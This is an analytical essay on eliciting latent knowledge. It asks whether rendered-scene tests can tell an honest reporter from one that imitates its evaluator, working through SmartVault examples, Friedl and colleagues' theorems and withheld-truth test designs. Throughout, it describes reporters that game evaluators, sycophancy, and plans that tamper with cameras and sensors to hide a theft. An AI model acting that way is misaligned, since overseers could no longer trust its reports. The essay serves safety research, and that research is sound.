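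An appendix to their work illustrates the problem with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Three rules fully determine how the grid changes at each step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

In the appendix, the predictor has the rules and starts with every possible history of the grid. It discards the histories that conflict with the observations and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. Object A has size 4 and stays still. Object D has size 5 and moves diagonally, so if there is a D at position (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.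 They label any confusing activity "active" and expect it to emit a D on 2 per cent of steps.

Now someone asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. Let P(*c*) be the probability that the predictor gives to a history *c*. The direct translator computes

T = Σ P(*c*) × *m*(*c*),

where *m*(*c*) is 1 if the cells at that place and time form the pattern that people call D, and 0 if they do not. The human simulator computes

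H = Σ P(*c*) × *h*(*c*),

where *h*(*c*) is the probability that a person who saw only the block counts from *c* would give to a D being there. Both sums run over all the histories that the predictor still considers possible. If a burst of random activity happens to change the counts just as a passing D would, *h*(*c*) is high and *m*(*c*) is 0.

To compute *m*(*c*), the direct translator needs a function that turns the name of an object into a pattern of cells. The appendix calls this function convert_pattern, but in place of its code gives only a comment saying that it returns the right pattern. The function is easy to write for a D, which is the five-cell pattern called a glider. But the three rules of the game do not mention gliders, so someone had to notice them and decide to treat them as things.

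The function can also grow large because it has to store every cell of every pattern, whereas the rules people use to predict an object need not get much longer as the object gets bigger. Christiano and colleagues conclude that for big enough objects, the direct translator could be both longer and slower to run than the human simulator. A training method that prefers short or fast reporters might then choose the human simulator.

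The Alignment Research Center's later post *Finding gliders in the game of life* returns to this example. It tries to locate gliders inside a model by looking for the reason behind certain correlations in the model's output, and claims that the same approach would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory. Finding gliders was a research problem even though the game's rules are simple and fully known.

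### What a designed scene can contain

The designers of a rendered scene put an object named "diamond" in the scene state before there is any picture, so nobody has to discover which part of the state is the diamond.

Designers can easily give such a scene a bad viewpoint, as with the coin under the upturned cup. They could also recreate the grasping robot and record exactly where its fingers are. They can include tampering as well, such as removing the diamond and placing a photograph of it in front of the virtual camera. The scene state then lists the photograph and shows that the diamond is gone. But the official answer is reliable only when the tampering leaves the state accurate. If a plan exploited a fault like the one that reported contact between a gripper and a bell when there was a gap between them, the official answer would be wrong too.

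Evidence can also be too hard to interpret. A picture could show 200 tangled strings, and the question could be which two ends belong to the same string. Even if every string were visible along its whole length, a person could need days to trace them all, while the annotation program would look up the answer at once.

In these scenes, a person who has only the picture cannot check the answer, but the designers can, using the scene state. A test could therefore give the labeller less information than the scorer.

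Missing concepts are harder to include. A predictor trained on the footage may develop variables that match none of the designers' own, such as the product of reflectance and illumination. This would be a real ontology mismatch, but the designers could still grade the reporter's answers about the diamond, because they know where the diamond is. They cannot grade answers about a concept that they have no way to find in the state. Suppose they rendered an enormous Game of Life that formed complicated structures nobody had planned or named. They would have an exact record of every cell, but until someone wrote the equivalent of convert_pattern for those structures, they would have no official answers for grading a reporter.

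## Why a high score on rendered scenes fits both reporters

Suppose a team builds the small SmartVault out of rendered blocks, and its reporter answers 98 per cent of the test questions correctly. The team would like to conclude that it has trained a direct translator. The case against that conclusion has three premises:

1. The score counts only answers to renderer-checkable questions.
2. The labeller and the scorer are the same annotation program.
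3. On renderer-checkable questions, an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator give the same answers.

If all three hold, either reporter would earn the same score, so the score cannot show which one the team has.

An annotation program, rather than a person, supplies the labels in such a test, so the competing reporter in this argument is the evaluation simulator, which imitates that program. It works out from the latents what the program would return and gives that as its answer.

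### The odds after 1,000 scenes

Bayes' rule shows how much the score should change the team's mind:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score if the reporter is honest, divided by its probability if the reporter is an evaluation simulator.

Say the team starts with even odds and asks one question about each of 1,000 new scenes. The predictor's latents are slightly imprecise, so either kind of reporter would be right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly 980 correct answers is

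*N* × 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰,

where *N* is the number of ways to pick the 20 scenes with wrong answers. This comes to about 9 per cent for an honest reporter and the same 9 per cent for an evaluation simulator. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay even.

Testing more scenes would not help distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator, because both have the same expected accuracy. A small difference in expected accuracy would change the result. If the simulator were right only 97 per cent of the time, 980 correct answers would favour honesty by about 7 to 1. The same score would favour honesty over random yes-or-no guessing by more than 10²⁵⁸ to 1, so it is overwhelming evidence that the reporter has learned to answer the questions. But a team that had grounds to think honesty three times as likely as simulation before the test would still think so afterwards.

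Even if their accuracy is equal, we might be able to tell the two reporters apart if they make mistakes in different scenes. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim in its last premise, that the reporters give the same answer in every scene, even where both are wrong.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in any finite evaluation of a model's behaviour when the model may act on information correlated with being evaluated. The result assumes that some possible explanations of the behaviour agree on everything the evaluation covers but diverge elsewhere. That is easy to believe for a network with billions of parameters.

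### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues turn the argument into theorems about causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net in which some variables are decisions made by an agent and one is the agent's reward, called the utility. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides.

In a diagram of the rendered test, the reporter's answer is the decision. The evaluator is a separate variable, with arrows from whatever it can observe. The reporter earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise.

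A distributional shift is a change in the rule that sets a variable's value. In the weather reporter example, a shift occurs when the wind gauge at the station jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers check the answers against a different station, a good reporter will stop repeating the reading and infer the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its answers get the highest possible reward under every shift.

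They illustrate the gap between honesty and truthfulness with football. A referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but wrong, because he lacked the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have taken bribes, so he rules out a good goal. He too is honest but wrong, because he has a bad model of the world.

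By Theorem 4.1, this gap closes when the agent's observations determine the right answer and its capability is above some level. Its best guesses are then always correct, so the honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent's model of its environment approaches the true model as the agent approaches robust capability. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so a close enough model gives it more than one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

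The colour of a mug in plain view meets the condition, but a coin under an upturned cup does not if the reporter has only one picture.

The theorem implies that a team using exact labels to reward true answers would also reward honest ones. Friedl and colleagues show why these rewards are not enough once the agent leaves the situations it trained in.

### When training cannot separate two goals

Lemma 1 applies to any two goals, one right and one wrong, that call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other situation. If training might produce any agent that does well in the training situations, it might produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. In the training situations, this agent also behaves perfectly by the standard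 of the right goal, so training might produce it.

The two theorems on eliciting latent knowledge apply this to an evaluator who sometimes errs. Theorem 5.1 covers learnable mistakes during training, which are cases where, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

For example, a person might label footage of a convincing fake diamond on a pedestal. From the latents, the reporter estimates a 5 per cent chance that the real diamond is there and a 90 per cent chance that the person will say it is. The expected reward is then 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". A reporter that always chooses the answer with the higher expected reward must say "yes", even though it estimates that the diamond is probably not there. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

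Random slips do not have this effect. If the labeller knows the facts but presses the wrong button one time in ten, "no" scores 0.86 on average, and honest reporting still scores highest. A reporter could memorise random slips in a finite set of training labels, but it could not predict new ones.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction informally. It cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. The errors that persist tend to be systematic. The paper's example is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, a simple bad habit that fits many of the labels.

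Theorem 5.2 is closer to the rendered test because it assumes the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Training may still produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in another situation and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The evaluator's error-free record in training is consistent with two rewards, one for saying what is most probably true and one for matching the evaluator. These rewards favor the same answers in training but different answers wherever the evaluator errs.

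Exact labels thus remove the guarantee of a bad outcome in Theorem 5.1 but leave the risk in Theorem 5.2. Removing that guarantee may still make them worth having. Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method with some built-in preference for the honest reporter could tolerate a small rate of labelling errors. A method that needed only 10,000 examples could work with any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas one that needed a billion examples might require an error rate of around one in a billion.

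### What the theorems assume

The most important assumption in Theorem 5.2 is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Given this assumption, the theorem is not surprising, and it gives no probability for the bad outcome. In their abstract, they omit the assumption and claim more broadly that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a method might judge agents only by their behaviour and still favour honest ones, because of the network's design or because networks tend to learn simple rules first. The theorem would not apply if developers could show that their method had such a bias, but a high score would not show it.

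An experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests that training can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged when two responses earn equal reward. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for calling it wrong and *s* for calling it right, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values of *s* were spread evenly, the two responses earned the same reward on average. The model accepted 47.4 per cent of wrong sums before training and 47.9 per cent after.

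They also trained versions with a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was, which breaks the tie whenever *s* is below 1. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, these versions accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong sums on average. But six of the nine runs learned to follow the label and three did not, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The sums are far simpler than anything in the SmartVault, and the model was already sycophantic. The experiment still shows that developers may not know which behaviour they will get even when the reward favours one.

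Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, which keeps ontology mismatch out of the theorems. They also assume that every question refers to one variable and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all environments that meet three further conditions: there is a single decision, the best behaviour depends on the situation, and the agent's answers change nothing in the world except its reward. The last condition fits a reporter in a test better than one whose answers decide which plan the SmartVault carries out. Theorem 5.2 does not need these three conditions.

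### A checker that is right in every scene

Friedl and colleagues say that an infallible evaluator cannot make learnable mistakes, but they do not discuss what happens to Theorem 5.2 in that case. The next step is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results.

Theorem 5.2 needs a situation outside training in which the evaluator errs. If the annotation program is right in every possible scene, there is no such situation. This alone would not prove that the failure is absent, because the theorem only gives one way for it to arise. A direct argument does. Let *Y* be the true answer to a question and *E* the program's output. If *E* = *Y* in every scene, then for any information *i* that the reporter has, and any answer *y*,

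P(*E* = *y* | *i*) = P(*Y* = *y* | *i*).

An evaluation simulator picks the *y* that makes the left side largest, and an honest reporter picks the *y* that makes the right side largest. Apart from exact ties, they always pick the same *y*. If the latents give a 30 per cent probability that a coin is under the cup, both answer "no", and both are wrong if the coin is there.

So the human-simulator failure, in its general form, cannot appear on those questions in those scenes. A reporter can still score badly there because of a different fault. For example, it may have learned to infer an object's shape from its colour, and the new scenes break that pattern.

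The two reporters may not even differ in what they compute. To predict an annotation program's output, a reporter has to estimate the relevant part of the scene state and apply the program's rule, and it has to do much the same to answer honestly. If so, whether it is honest or simulating the checker depends on what it would do outside these scenes.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the reporter must have an accurate model of the checker, because a reporter whose model wrongly predicted mistakes might reproduce mistakes that the program doesn't make. Robust capability would provide an accurate model, at least under the conditions of Theorem 4.1. Second, "every possible scene" can include any change to the objects, lights and camera, but not a change to the program. A shift in the formalism of Friedl and colleagues may alter the rule for any variable, including the evaluator. A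 new bug in the annotation code or a plan that corrupted the stored scene state would be such a shift, and either would bring back the situation that Theorem 5.2 describes.

### How far the premises hold

The premise about renderer-checkable questions holds for most scores, because a score can only include answers that something has graded. The exceptions are benchmarks that add a judge, such as IR3D-Bench, which uses GPT-4o. Such a judge can make mistakes, so the two reporters could give different answers to the questions it grades. The rating would not reveal this difference, because the judge would give full marks to a reporter that made the same mistakes.

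The labeller and the scorer are usually the same. In CLEVR, the same kind of annotation program produces the answers for training and testing. Testing on new scenes does not change this. It shows whether a reporter's rule carries over to new arrangements of blocks, and both reporters have rules that do. Designers can make the labeller and scorer differ by giving the labeller less information.

The claim that the reporters agree holds almost by definition if "true" means whatever the designers accept as true, but it fails if "true" means what people had in mind when they asked. Annotation programs sometimes get that wrong, as the audit of robot success checkers found. Suppose a program is wrong in 2 per cent of scenes, in a way that a reporter could learn. An honest reporter with perfect knowledge would then score 98 per cent and a perfect evaluation simulator would score 100, so a flawless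 score would be evidence of simulation.

Real reporters are also imperfect, and one kind may be harder to learn than the other. If direct translation took more training, an honest reporter might score lower after the same number of examples, and the score would then be some evidence of which kind the team had trained. But to tell which kind a lower score favours, the team would need to know in advance how accurate each should be. The 2021 work gives arguments both ways about which is harder to learn, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work but may have to handle an enormous predictor.

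### Labels that punish human mistakes

A defender of rendered tests could object that exact labels penalise a human simulator, the reporter we are worried about, wherever people misjudge the picture. For example, a small block close to the camera can look the same size as a large block further away. If people would get 300 out of 10,000 training scenes wrong, a reporter that reproduces their judgements will get the same 300 wrong. A direct translator with accurate latents will match all 10,000 labels, so training will select the direct translator.

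This is correct, which is why Christiano and colleagues would welcome ground-truth labels. A reporter that does well on such scenes is probably not a plain human simulator, at least for questions about blocks.

These labels are missing in the case people fear. No one has a scene state for a real vault, and if they did, they could look up the diamond without a reporter. The team can train the reporter on rendered scenes alone and hope it behaves the same way on real footage, but the rendered labels do not determine what it should say about a question that no annotation program covers. A reporter that imitates annotation programs has nothing to imitate on such a question.

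The team could instead add real footage with labels from people. A reporter could then fit every label in the combined training set, even if the people were often mistaken, by giving the annotation program's answer for rendered scenes and a person's answer for real ones. It would get a top score on the rendered test but fail to report a well-hidden theft in real footage. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues, this reporter is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a program for rendered footage and a person for real footage.

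Training might not find this reporter. It needs two rules and a way to tell rendered footage from real footage, so a preference for simple rules would count against it if the people's labels contained no mistakes. If those labels contained systematic mistakes, it would fit them better than any honest reporter. A modern network can also easily tell rendered blocks from a real room. Training on renderer labels may well make honesty more likely, but a high score on more rendered scenes would not measure how much more likely.

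### Variables left out of training

The team could also train the reporter on questions about shape, colour and position but not material, and then test whether it can identify which blocks are metal. Success would suggest that the reporter has a general ability to translate the predictor's latents, because its training included no labels for material.

Such a result would rule out a reporter that had learned a separate rule for each trained variable, since it would have no rule for material and should do little better than guess. An evaluation simulator could still pass. The team can grade the answers only because it has an annotation program that reads material from the scene state, and a reporter that has learned to answer with whatever such a program would output will get material right too, even though it was not trained on material.

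What the team wants to infer is that the reporter will also be honest about questions that no program can check. There is a general argument that a method which could guarantee even a small step of this kind would have to be implausibly powerful. It starts with yes-or-no questions and a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. From these labels and a suitable predictor, the method produces a reporter with two guarantees:

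- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Every "yes" is correct, so the team can add the new cases to the easy set and apply the method again. It can use a different predictor each time, perhaps one trained on other sensors. As long as a predictor with useful latents exists for each larger set, the team can repeat the process until the set includes all cases.

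But in some of those cases, it is unclear whether the concepts in the question still apply. Suppose an operation turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it cannot digest any food on Earth and will starve. A diamond that undergoes the same change is as good as before. Whether the mirrored thing still counts as "a healthy dog" or "the diamond" depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and labels for easy, factual cases do not seem to contain that information. The argument's conclusion is that no method could offer both guarantees from such labels alone.

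This argument does not prove that translation cannot generalise usefully. The steps might shrink and never add up to all cases, or some stage might have no suitable predictor. A reporter could also decline to answer once a concept becomes unclear. It would still cover many cases with clear answers that people cannot label, such as a theft hidden behind a convincing fake, and Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to clear cases. The reporter does not seem to need to know what people care about to decide where to stop, since it could be cautious and stop well before the difficult cases.

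Each round of labels depends on every earlier "yes" being right, because a false one would go into the training data for the next round. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of adding no false "yes", the chance of getting through 50 rounds without one would be about 61 per cent. In a rendered scene, an annotation program can catch the error. The test on material shows that one step succeeded where someone could check it, but it doesn't guarantee that a step nobody can check will succeed.

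### Knowledge that is present but not reported

If a reporter scores high on new scenes, and the wording of the questions does not give the answers away, then the latents must contain the information. A wrong answer counts as the failure that Christiano and colleagues describe only if the system knows better, so that failure requires the information to be present. An informed honest answer requires it too.

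Latents that preserve the whole picture contain the answer to every question about visible objects in the weak sense that a good enough reporter could work it out, even if the predictor never did. This is why a probe can succeed even on a network with random weights.

A model also does not necessarily report what its latents contain. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that vision-language models make about properties such as colour, material and shape. They probed each layer of the model for evidence of both the object in question and its true property. They estimate that this evidence was present but not successfully used in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. After allowing for the probe's imperfections, the lower bounds are 77.5 and 61.0 per cent.

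These errors are probably not the human-simulator failure, even though the model has the right answer inside it and gives a wrong one. A person can usually see what colour a block is, so a human simulator would have answered correctly. Veikherman and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's poor use of visual information, which is more a problem of engineering than of honesty.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap where a model's vision component passes information to its language component. Linear probes could read object positions from the vision component with 100 per cent accuracy in all three models tested, but they were less accurate on the language layers.

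A model can also answer correctly without using the evidence that a probe finds. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks. They could read the visual evidence for the right answer from the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they blurred the pictures step by step, a substantial share of the answers never changed and were still marked correct, so those answers did not depend on the details that the blur removed. A team could make the same kind of check with a renderer by changing one object and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If it did, the team would know that the reporter used the information, but an evaluation simulator would use it too.

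A low score is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns against concluding too much from a failed probe, particularly one that pools features from different parts of a picture into a single summary. Which properties belong to which object may be easy to recover with one kind of probe and difficult with another. If a reporter fails on a rendered variable, the predictor may not represent that variable, or the reporter may have failed to find the representation. Neither would be the human-simulator failure, in which a system represents the correct answer but reports a person's mistaken conclusion.

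## Rendered tests that train only on what a person can see

The argument against rendered tests depends on one annotation program supplying both the training labels and the grades. Designers can instead take the labels from someone who sees only part of the scene, then use the full scene state to grade the trained reporter.

This is the best reply to the argument, and Christiano and colleagues suggest something like it in a footnote on approaching the problem in practice. They would like to test particular proposals by using weaker training data and evaluating the results against overseers held out from training. Friedl and colleagues also hope for benchmarks for proposed solutions, and for studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

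In another version of the football example from Friedl and colleagues, an infallible video referee reviews a referee's calls after the match, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. His best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, so the reward encourages honesty. Suppose instead that he trains on the verdicts of spectators with a poor view, and the video referee grades him only after training. If he does well on calls that the spectators would get wrong, he has not simply learned to agree with them.

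### Five conditions

A withheld-truth test can tell a direct translator from a human simulator if it meets five conditions:

1. All training labels come from the limited view.
2. The predictor has the hidden fact.
3. A reporter that imitates the labeller fits the training labels as well as an honest one does.
4. The two reporters give different answers in the test scenes.
5. The withheld truth influences neither the training nor the choice of method.

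The truth can affect the labels even if the labeller never sees it. Suppose the designers use the scene state to find the labeller's mistakes and delete those episodes from the training set. Every remaining label comes from the limited view, but the designers used the truth to choose which labels to keep. A team working with a real vault couldn't do this and would have to pick out the easy cases another way, such as by keeping only the labels that the labeller is sure of.

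How well the human simulator fits the training labels, compared with an honest reporter, determines what the test measures. If the simulator fits worse, training will tend to reject it and the difficulty never arises. The simulator would have fit better in the 2017 grasping task, where people approved of grasps that were not real. In that case, the test measures whether a method can produce an honest reporter from labels that favor the simulator, which Theorem 5.1 rules out for robustly capable reporters when the mistakes are learnable. If the two fit equally well, the test reproduces the situation in Theorem 5.2, where the evaluator errs only outside training.

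The two reporters must also disagree in the scenes that count towards the score. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes and only 20 of them would fool the labeller. A human simulator that gets all the ordinary scenes and two of the deceptive ones right scores 98.2 per cent. A direct translator that also gets all the ordinary scenes right, but 18 of the deceptive ones, scores 99.8 per cent. Anyone who saw only the totals might think both reporters were excellent, so the team should report scores on the 20 deceptive scenes separately.

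The last condition is easy to break by accident. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different reporters, as they did when Harris and colleagues trained on one-digit sums. If a method produces an honest reporter in one run out of ten, a team that makes 20 runs has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the team grades all 20 with the withheld truth and publishes the best, the method will usually appear to pass, even though nine runs in ten fail. With a real vault, the team would have no such grades and would not know which run to keep.

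The same problem arises when a team uses the withheld answers to decide how long to train or which penalty to apply. A team may need some such feedback to develop a method at all. It could develop the method on one set of deceptive scenes, then test the finished method on a different kind of deception whose answers nobody on the team has seen.

### Two scenes with the same pixels

A test that gives the predictor a single still image often fails because the predictor does not have the hidden fact. Suppose that in scene *s*₁ a diamond stands on a pedestal. In scene *s*₂ the pedestal is empty, but a picture of the diamond fills the camera's view. With suitable lighting, a renderer can make the two images identical:

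*R*(*s*₁) = *R*(*s*₂) = *x*.

A predictor that receives only *x* computes the same latents *z* for both scenes. Any reporter that reads only *z* must then give the same answer for both or choose at random. If the test contains equal numbers of the two scenes, even the best reporter will get only half of them right on average.

An honest reporter could give exactly the same answers as a human simulator on such a test. If 99 out of 100 images like *x* in the predictor's training came from real diamonds, the most probable answer is that the diamond is there. An honest reporter will give that answer every time, so it will be wrong whenever the image came from a picture of a diamond. A score of zero on those cases would then show only that the predictor had no way of knowing which images came from pictures.

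A definition from Friedl and colleagues rules this out. A variable is knowable at a decision if each possible set of observations leaves exactly one value with probability 1. They also define guessability, a seemingly weaker condition under which the observations single out one value as the most likely and that value is the true one with probability 1. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent, since a best guess that is never wrong leaves no probability for any other value. If a single image *x* could come from either scene, the diamond's presence is neither knowable nor guessable.

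In practice, the two images may differ. A printed picture may have a visible edge, a slight glare, or shadows that don't match the lamp. A predictor might detect these traces even if a person would miss them, and a still image could then be enough for it to tell the scenes apart. But the designers would have to show that the predictor had detected them, which is harder than giving it better evidence.

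The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for proposed solutions, describes a similar pair of worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to make it appear safe. The predicted footage is the same in both worlds, so a human simulator gives the same answers. The proposal is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. This can work only if the predictor has other information that distinguishes the worlds. In the SmartVault it does, because it also receives the planned actions.

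A rendered test can give the missing evidence to the predictor but not the labeller in three ways. Earlier frames might show the theft before the picture goes up. A list of the arm's commands would let the predictor work out what the arm did even while the camera was blocked. A second camera could show the pedestal from the side.

Even then, the predictor may not keep track of the diamond. If a picture blocks the camera for the rest of every episode, the predictor can forecast every later frame without doing so. Two of Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for saying that a model knows a fact apply here. The fact should matter for doing well at the training task, and some feature of the model's computation should help it do well because that feature tracks the fact. The designers can arrange this by letting the arm take the picture down in some episodes. A predictor that has lost track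 of the diamond will then forecast the wrong view of the pedestal.

### A rendered vault

This illustrative design combines these conditions. A camera faces a pedestal with a diamond on it, and a robot arm and a bin stand beside the pedestal. Each episode has 40 frames. The predictor receives the first five frames and the full list of the arm's commands, and forecasts the other 35 frames. A reporter reads the predictor's latents and answers "Is the diamond on the pedestal at the end?"

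The labeller sees only the last frame. In the episodes used to train the reporter, the arm either leaves the diamond alone or drops it in the bin, and never touches anything else. The last frame therefore always shows the pedestal as it is, and the labeller makes no mistakes.

In the test episodes, the arm drops the diamond in the bin, then holds a picture of the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera. The last frame looks like that of an episode in which nothing happened, so a labeller who saw it would say the diamond was there. The annotation program reads the diamond's position from the scene state and returns "no", but nobody uses that answer until the reporter has finished training.

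Unlike the reporter, the predictor trains on episodes with pictures, because its training needs only footage, not answers to questions. Some of these episodes run for another 20 frames, during which the arm lowers the picture. Before testing any reporter, the team can compare the predictor's forecasts of these extra frames with the rendered ones. If the predictor correctly forecasts an empty pedestal when the arm has used the bin, and a diamond when it has not, it has kept track of the diamond.

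This training could produce three reporters. The plain human simulator works out what the last frame will look like and answers as the labeller would, H(*q*, *x*₄₀). The direct translator answers T(*q*, *z*) from what the predictor represents about the diamond. The third, called the thorough simulator here, is the rendered version of the reporter that does better inference in the human Bayes net. It takes all the frames and commands, *o*, and answers H\*(*q*, *o*), the best human-style conclusion from them.

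The table gives their answers if they make no errors. The last row describes something that the test does not contain.

| What happens | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Plain human simulator | Direct translator | Thorough simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm leaves the diamond alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The arm drops the diamond in the bin | No | No | No | No |
| The arm drops it in the bin and holds up a picture of it | No | Yes | No | No |
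| The arm leaves it alone and holds up a picture of an empty pedestal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it by a method that no person could understand from the footage and commands | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All three reporters fit the training episodes in the first two rows. With the picture of the diamond, the plain human simulator gives the wrong answer, but the thorough simulator gives the right one, because anyone who watched the arm drop the diamond in the bin would know it was gone.

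The fourth row is a control. If the answer is "no" in every deceptive scene, a reporter that outputs "no" for anything unfamiliar will do well without translating anything. It will also do well on the ordinary episodes, since those are familiar. It would fail on scenes in which the diamond stays behind a picture of an empty pedestal, because the correct answer there is "yes".

### What 18 correct answers out of 20 would show

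Suppose the team tests a reporter on 20 scenes in which the arm holds up a picture of the diamond, and 18 answers are correct. Real reporters make errors, so assume that a direct translator would be right in each scene with probability 0.9, and a plain human simulator with probability 0.1. The simulator is sometimes right because its model of the labeller is imperfect, so it occasionally says "no" when the labeller would have said "yes".

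If the errors are independent, the probability of 18 correct answers is *N* × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² for the direct translator and *N* × 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9² for the plain human simulator, where *N* is the number of ways to choose the two scenes with wrong answers. *N* cancels, and the likelihood ratio is

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1¹⁸ × 0.9²) = (0.9 / 0.1)¹⁶ = 9¹⁶,

or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. In the earlier example, in which the labeller and the scorer were the same program, 1,000 scenes gave a ratio of 1. Here, 20 scenes are enough to all but rule out the plain human simulator, because the two reporters give different answers in all of them.

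The thorough simulator would also be right with probability 0.9, since it relies on the same predictor and the arm uses the same bin. The likelihood ratio between it and the direct translator is therefore 1. If the team began by giving each of the three reporters a probability of one third, it should now give the plain human simulator a probability near zero and the other two about one half each.

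The figure of 9¹⁶ depends heavily on the assumption that the 20 scenes are independent chances to detect a plain human simulator. But they all use the same arm, kind of picture and trained reporter, so whatever makes the reporter right in one scene will probably make it right in most of the others.

For example, the reporter's model of the labeller might consistently predict that a person would notice the edge of the picture, although the actual labeller never does. The reporter would still give the answer it predicts the labeller would give, but that answer would be "no" in nearly every picture scene. Suppose a plain human simulator has a 1 per cent chance of having a fault like this, which raises its success rate to 0.9. The probability that it gets 18 right is then about one hundredth of the direct translator's, so the likelihood ratio is about 100. More scenes of the same kind would not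 raise the ratio above 100, because the faulty simulator would pass those too.

Different tricks would help more than extra copies of the same one. The arm could put a glass replica on the pedestal, place a mirror so that the camera films a different diamond, or replace the live footage with a recording. A consistent mistake about the edges of pictures would not help a simulator with a replica. But the same designers would devise all the tricks, and a thorough simulator could detect any that a person could recognise from the full footage and commands.

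### Missing information and missing understanding

The labeller in the rendered vault has too little information, and showing them the other 39 frames would fix the problem in a few seconds. Among Friedl and colleagues' examples, the labeller is like an astronomer without a telescope, not like the drone operator, who has the data but cannot interpret it.

In the more troubling SmartVault thefts, such as the drone operator's, the owner has the footage and the list of actions but still cannot work out that the diamond is gone. A test that hides 39 frames can show whether a reporter uses facts that the labeller did not see, but not whether it would also use facts that the labeller could not have understood.

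Designers can get closer to the drone operator's position by limiting the labeller's skill or time. The labeller might see the whole episode but have only one second to answer, or a small program that makes predictable errors might replace the labeller. But someone more skilled, or with more time, could still reach the right answer by ordinary reasoning, and a reporter could pass the test by simulating that person.

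The designers must also have the concept that they hide in order to write the annotation program and the arm's script. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a response to the 2021 work, uses nearly the same example: a person might want to check whether the predictor expects a screen showing a diamond to appear in front of the camera. Once somebody thinks to ask that question, its meaning is clear. An attack that no one has a concept for could appear in the script only by accident, and then there would be no program to detect it.

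Passing such a test would therefore be weak evidence that a method can handle severe ontology mismatch. It would show only that the method can find a concept that the designers have and that the predictor needs to forecast footage.

### Simulating a person who sees more

If a reporter fails the picture test, an obvious remedy is to add a side camera that the predictor does not have to forecast, and let the labeller watch its footage before answering. The labeller would then see the empty pedestal behind the picture and answer correctly. Training on those labels would penalise a reporter that simulated someone who saw only the front camera's footage.

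However, the reporter could also learn to predict the side camera's footage, *c*. The labels are now H(*q*, *o*, *c*), and a reporter can use the latents to compute an estimate *ĉ* and answer H(*q*, *o*, *ĉ*). This is still a human simulator, but it simulates someone who sees the footage from both cameras. It fails when a theft would fool that person, or when they would not understand what they saw.

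Predicting the view from one more camera may take little extra computation, because the predictor has already inferred where the objects are and can use their positions to compute how they look from the side. If the reporter is uncertain whether the camera exists, it can still estimate what such a camera would show and answer as a person with that footage would.

One could object that the system has no reason to take the side camera into account if the developers collect all the data before they install it and leave out any record of their plans. This seems a reasonable hope for a small predictor in a rendered world, where the developers control everything. It is less reassuring for a system that knows a lot about how people guard valuables, since it could guess that they might install a second camera.

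Another proposal is to choose sensors at random and train the system to predict any sensor's readings from a description of the sensor. People could then ask about many more sensors than they could install. In the real world, the training data would contain readings only from sensors that somebody had built. If the system can tell which sensors exist, its predictions for the others may be useless, because training never tested them.

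A renderer removes this difficulty, because it can compute the view from any point without putting a camera there. The method might therefore work better in a rendered test than in a real vault. A real plan could also include searching for new sensors and tampering with each one found. In an extreme case, tiny machines could replace every object in the room with an imitation that no experiment or additional sensor would expose. If someone cracked an egg, the machines would make the right sound and supply the yolk.

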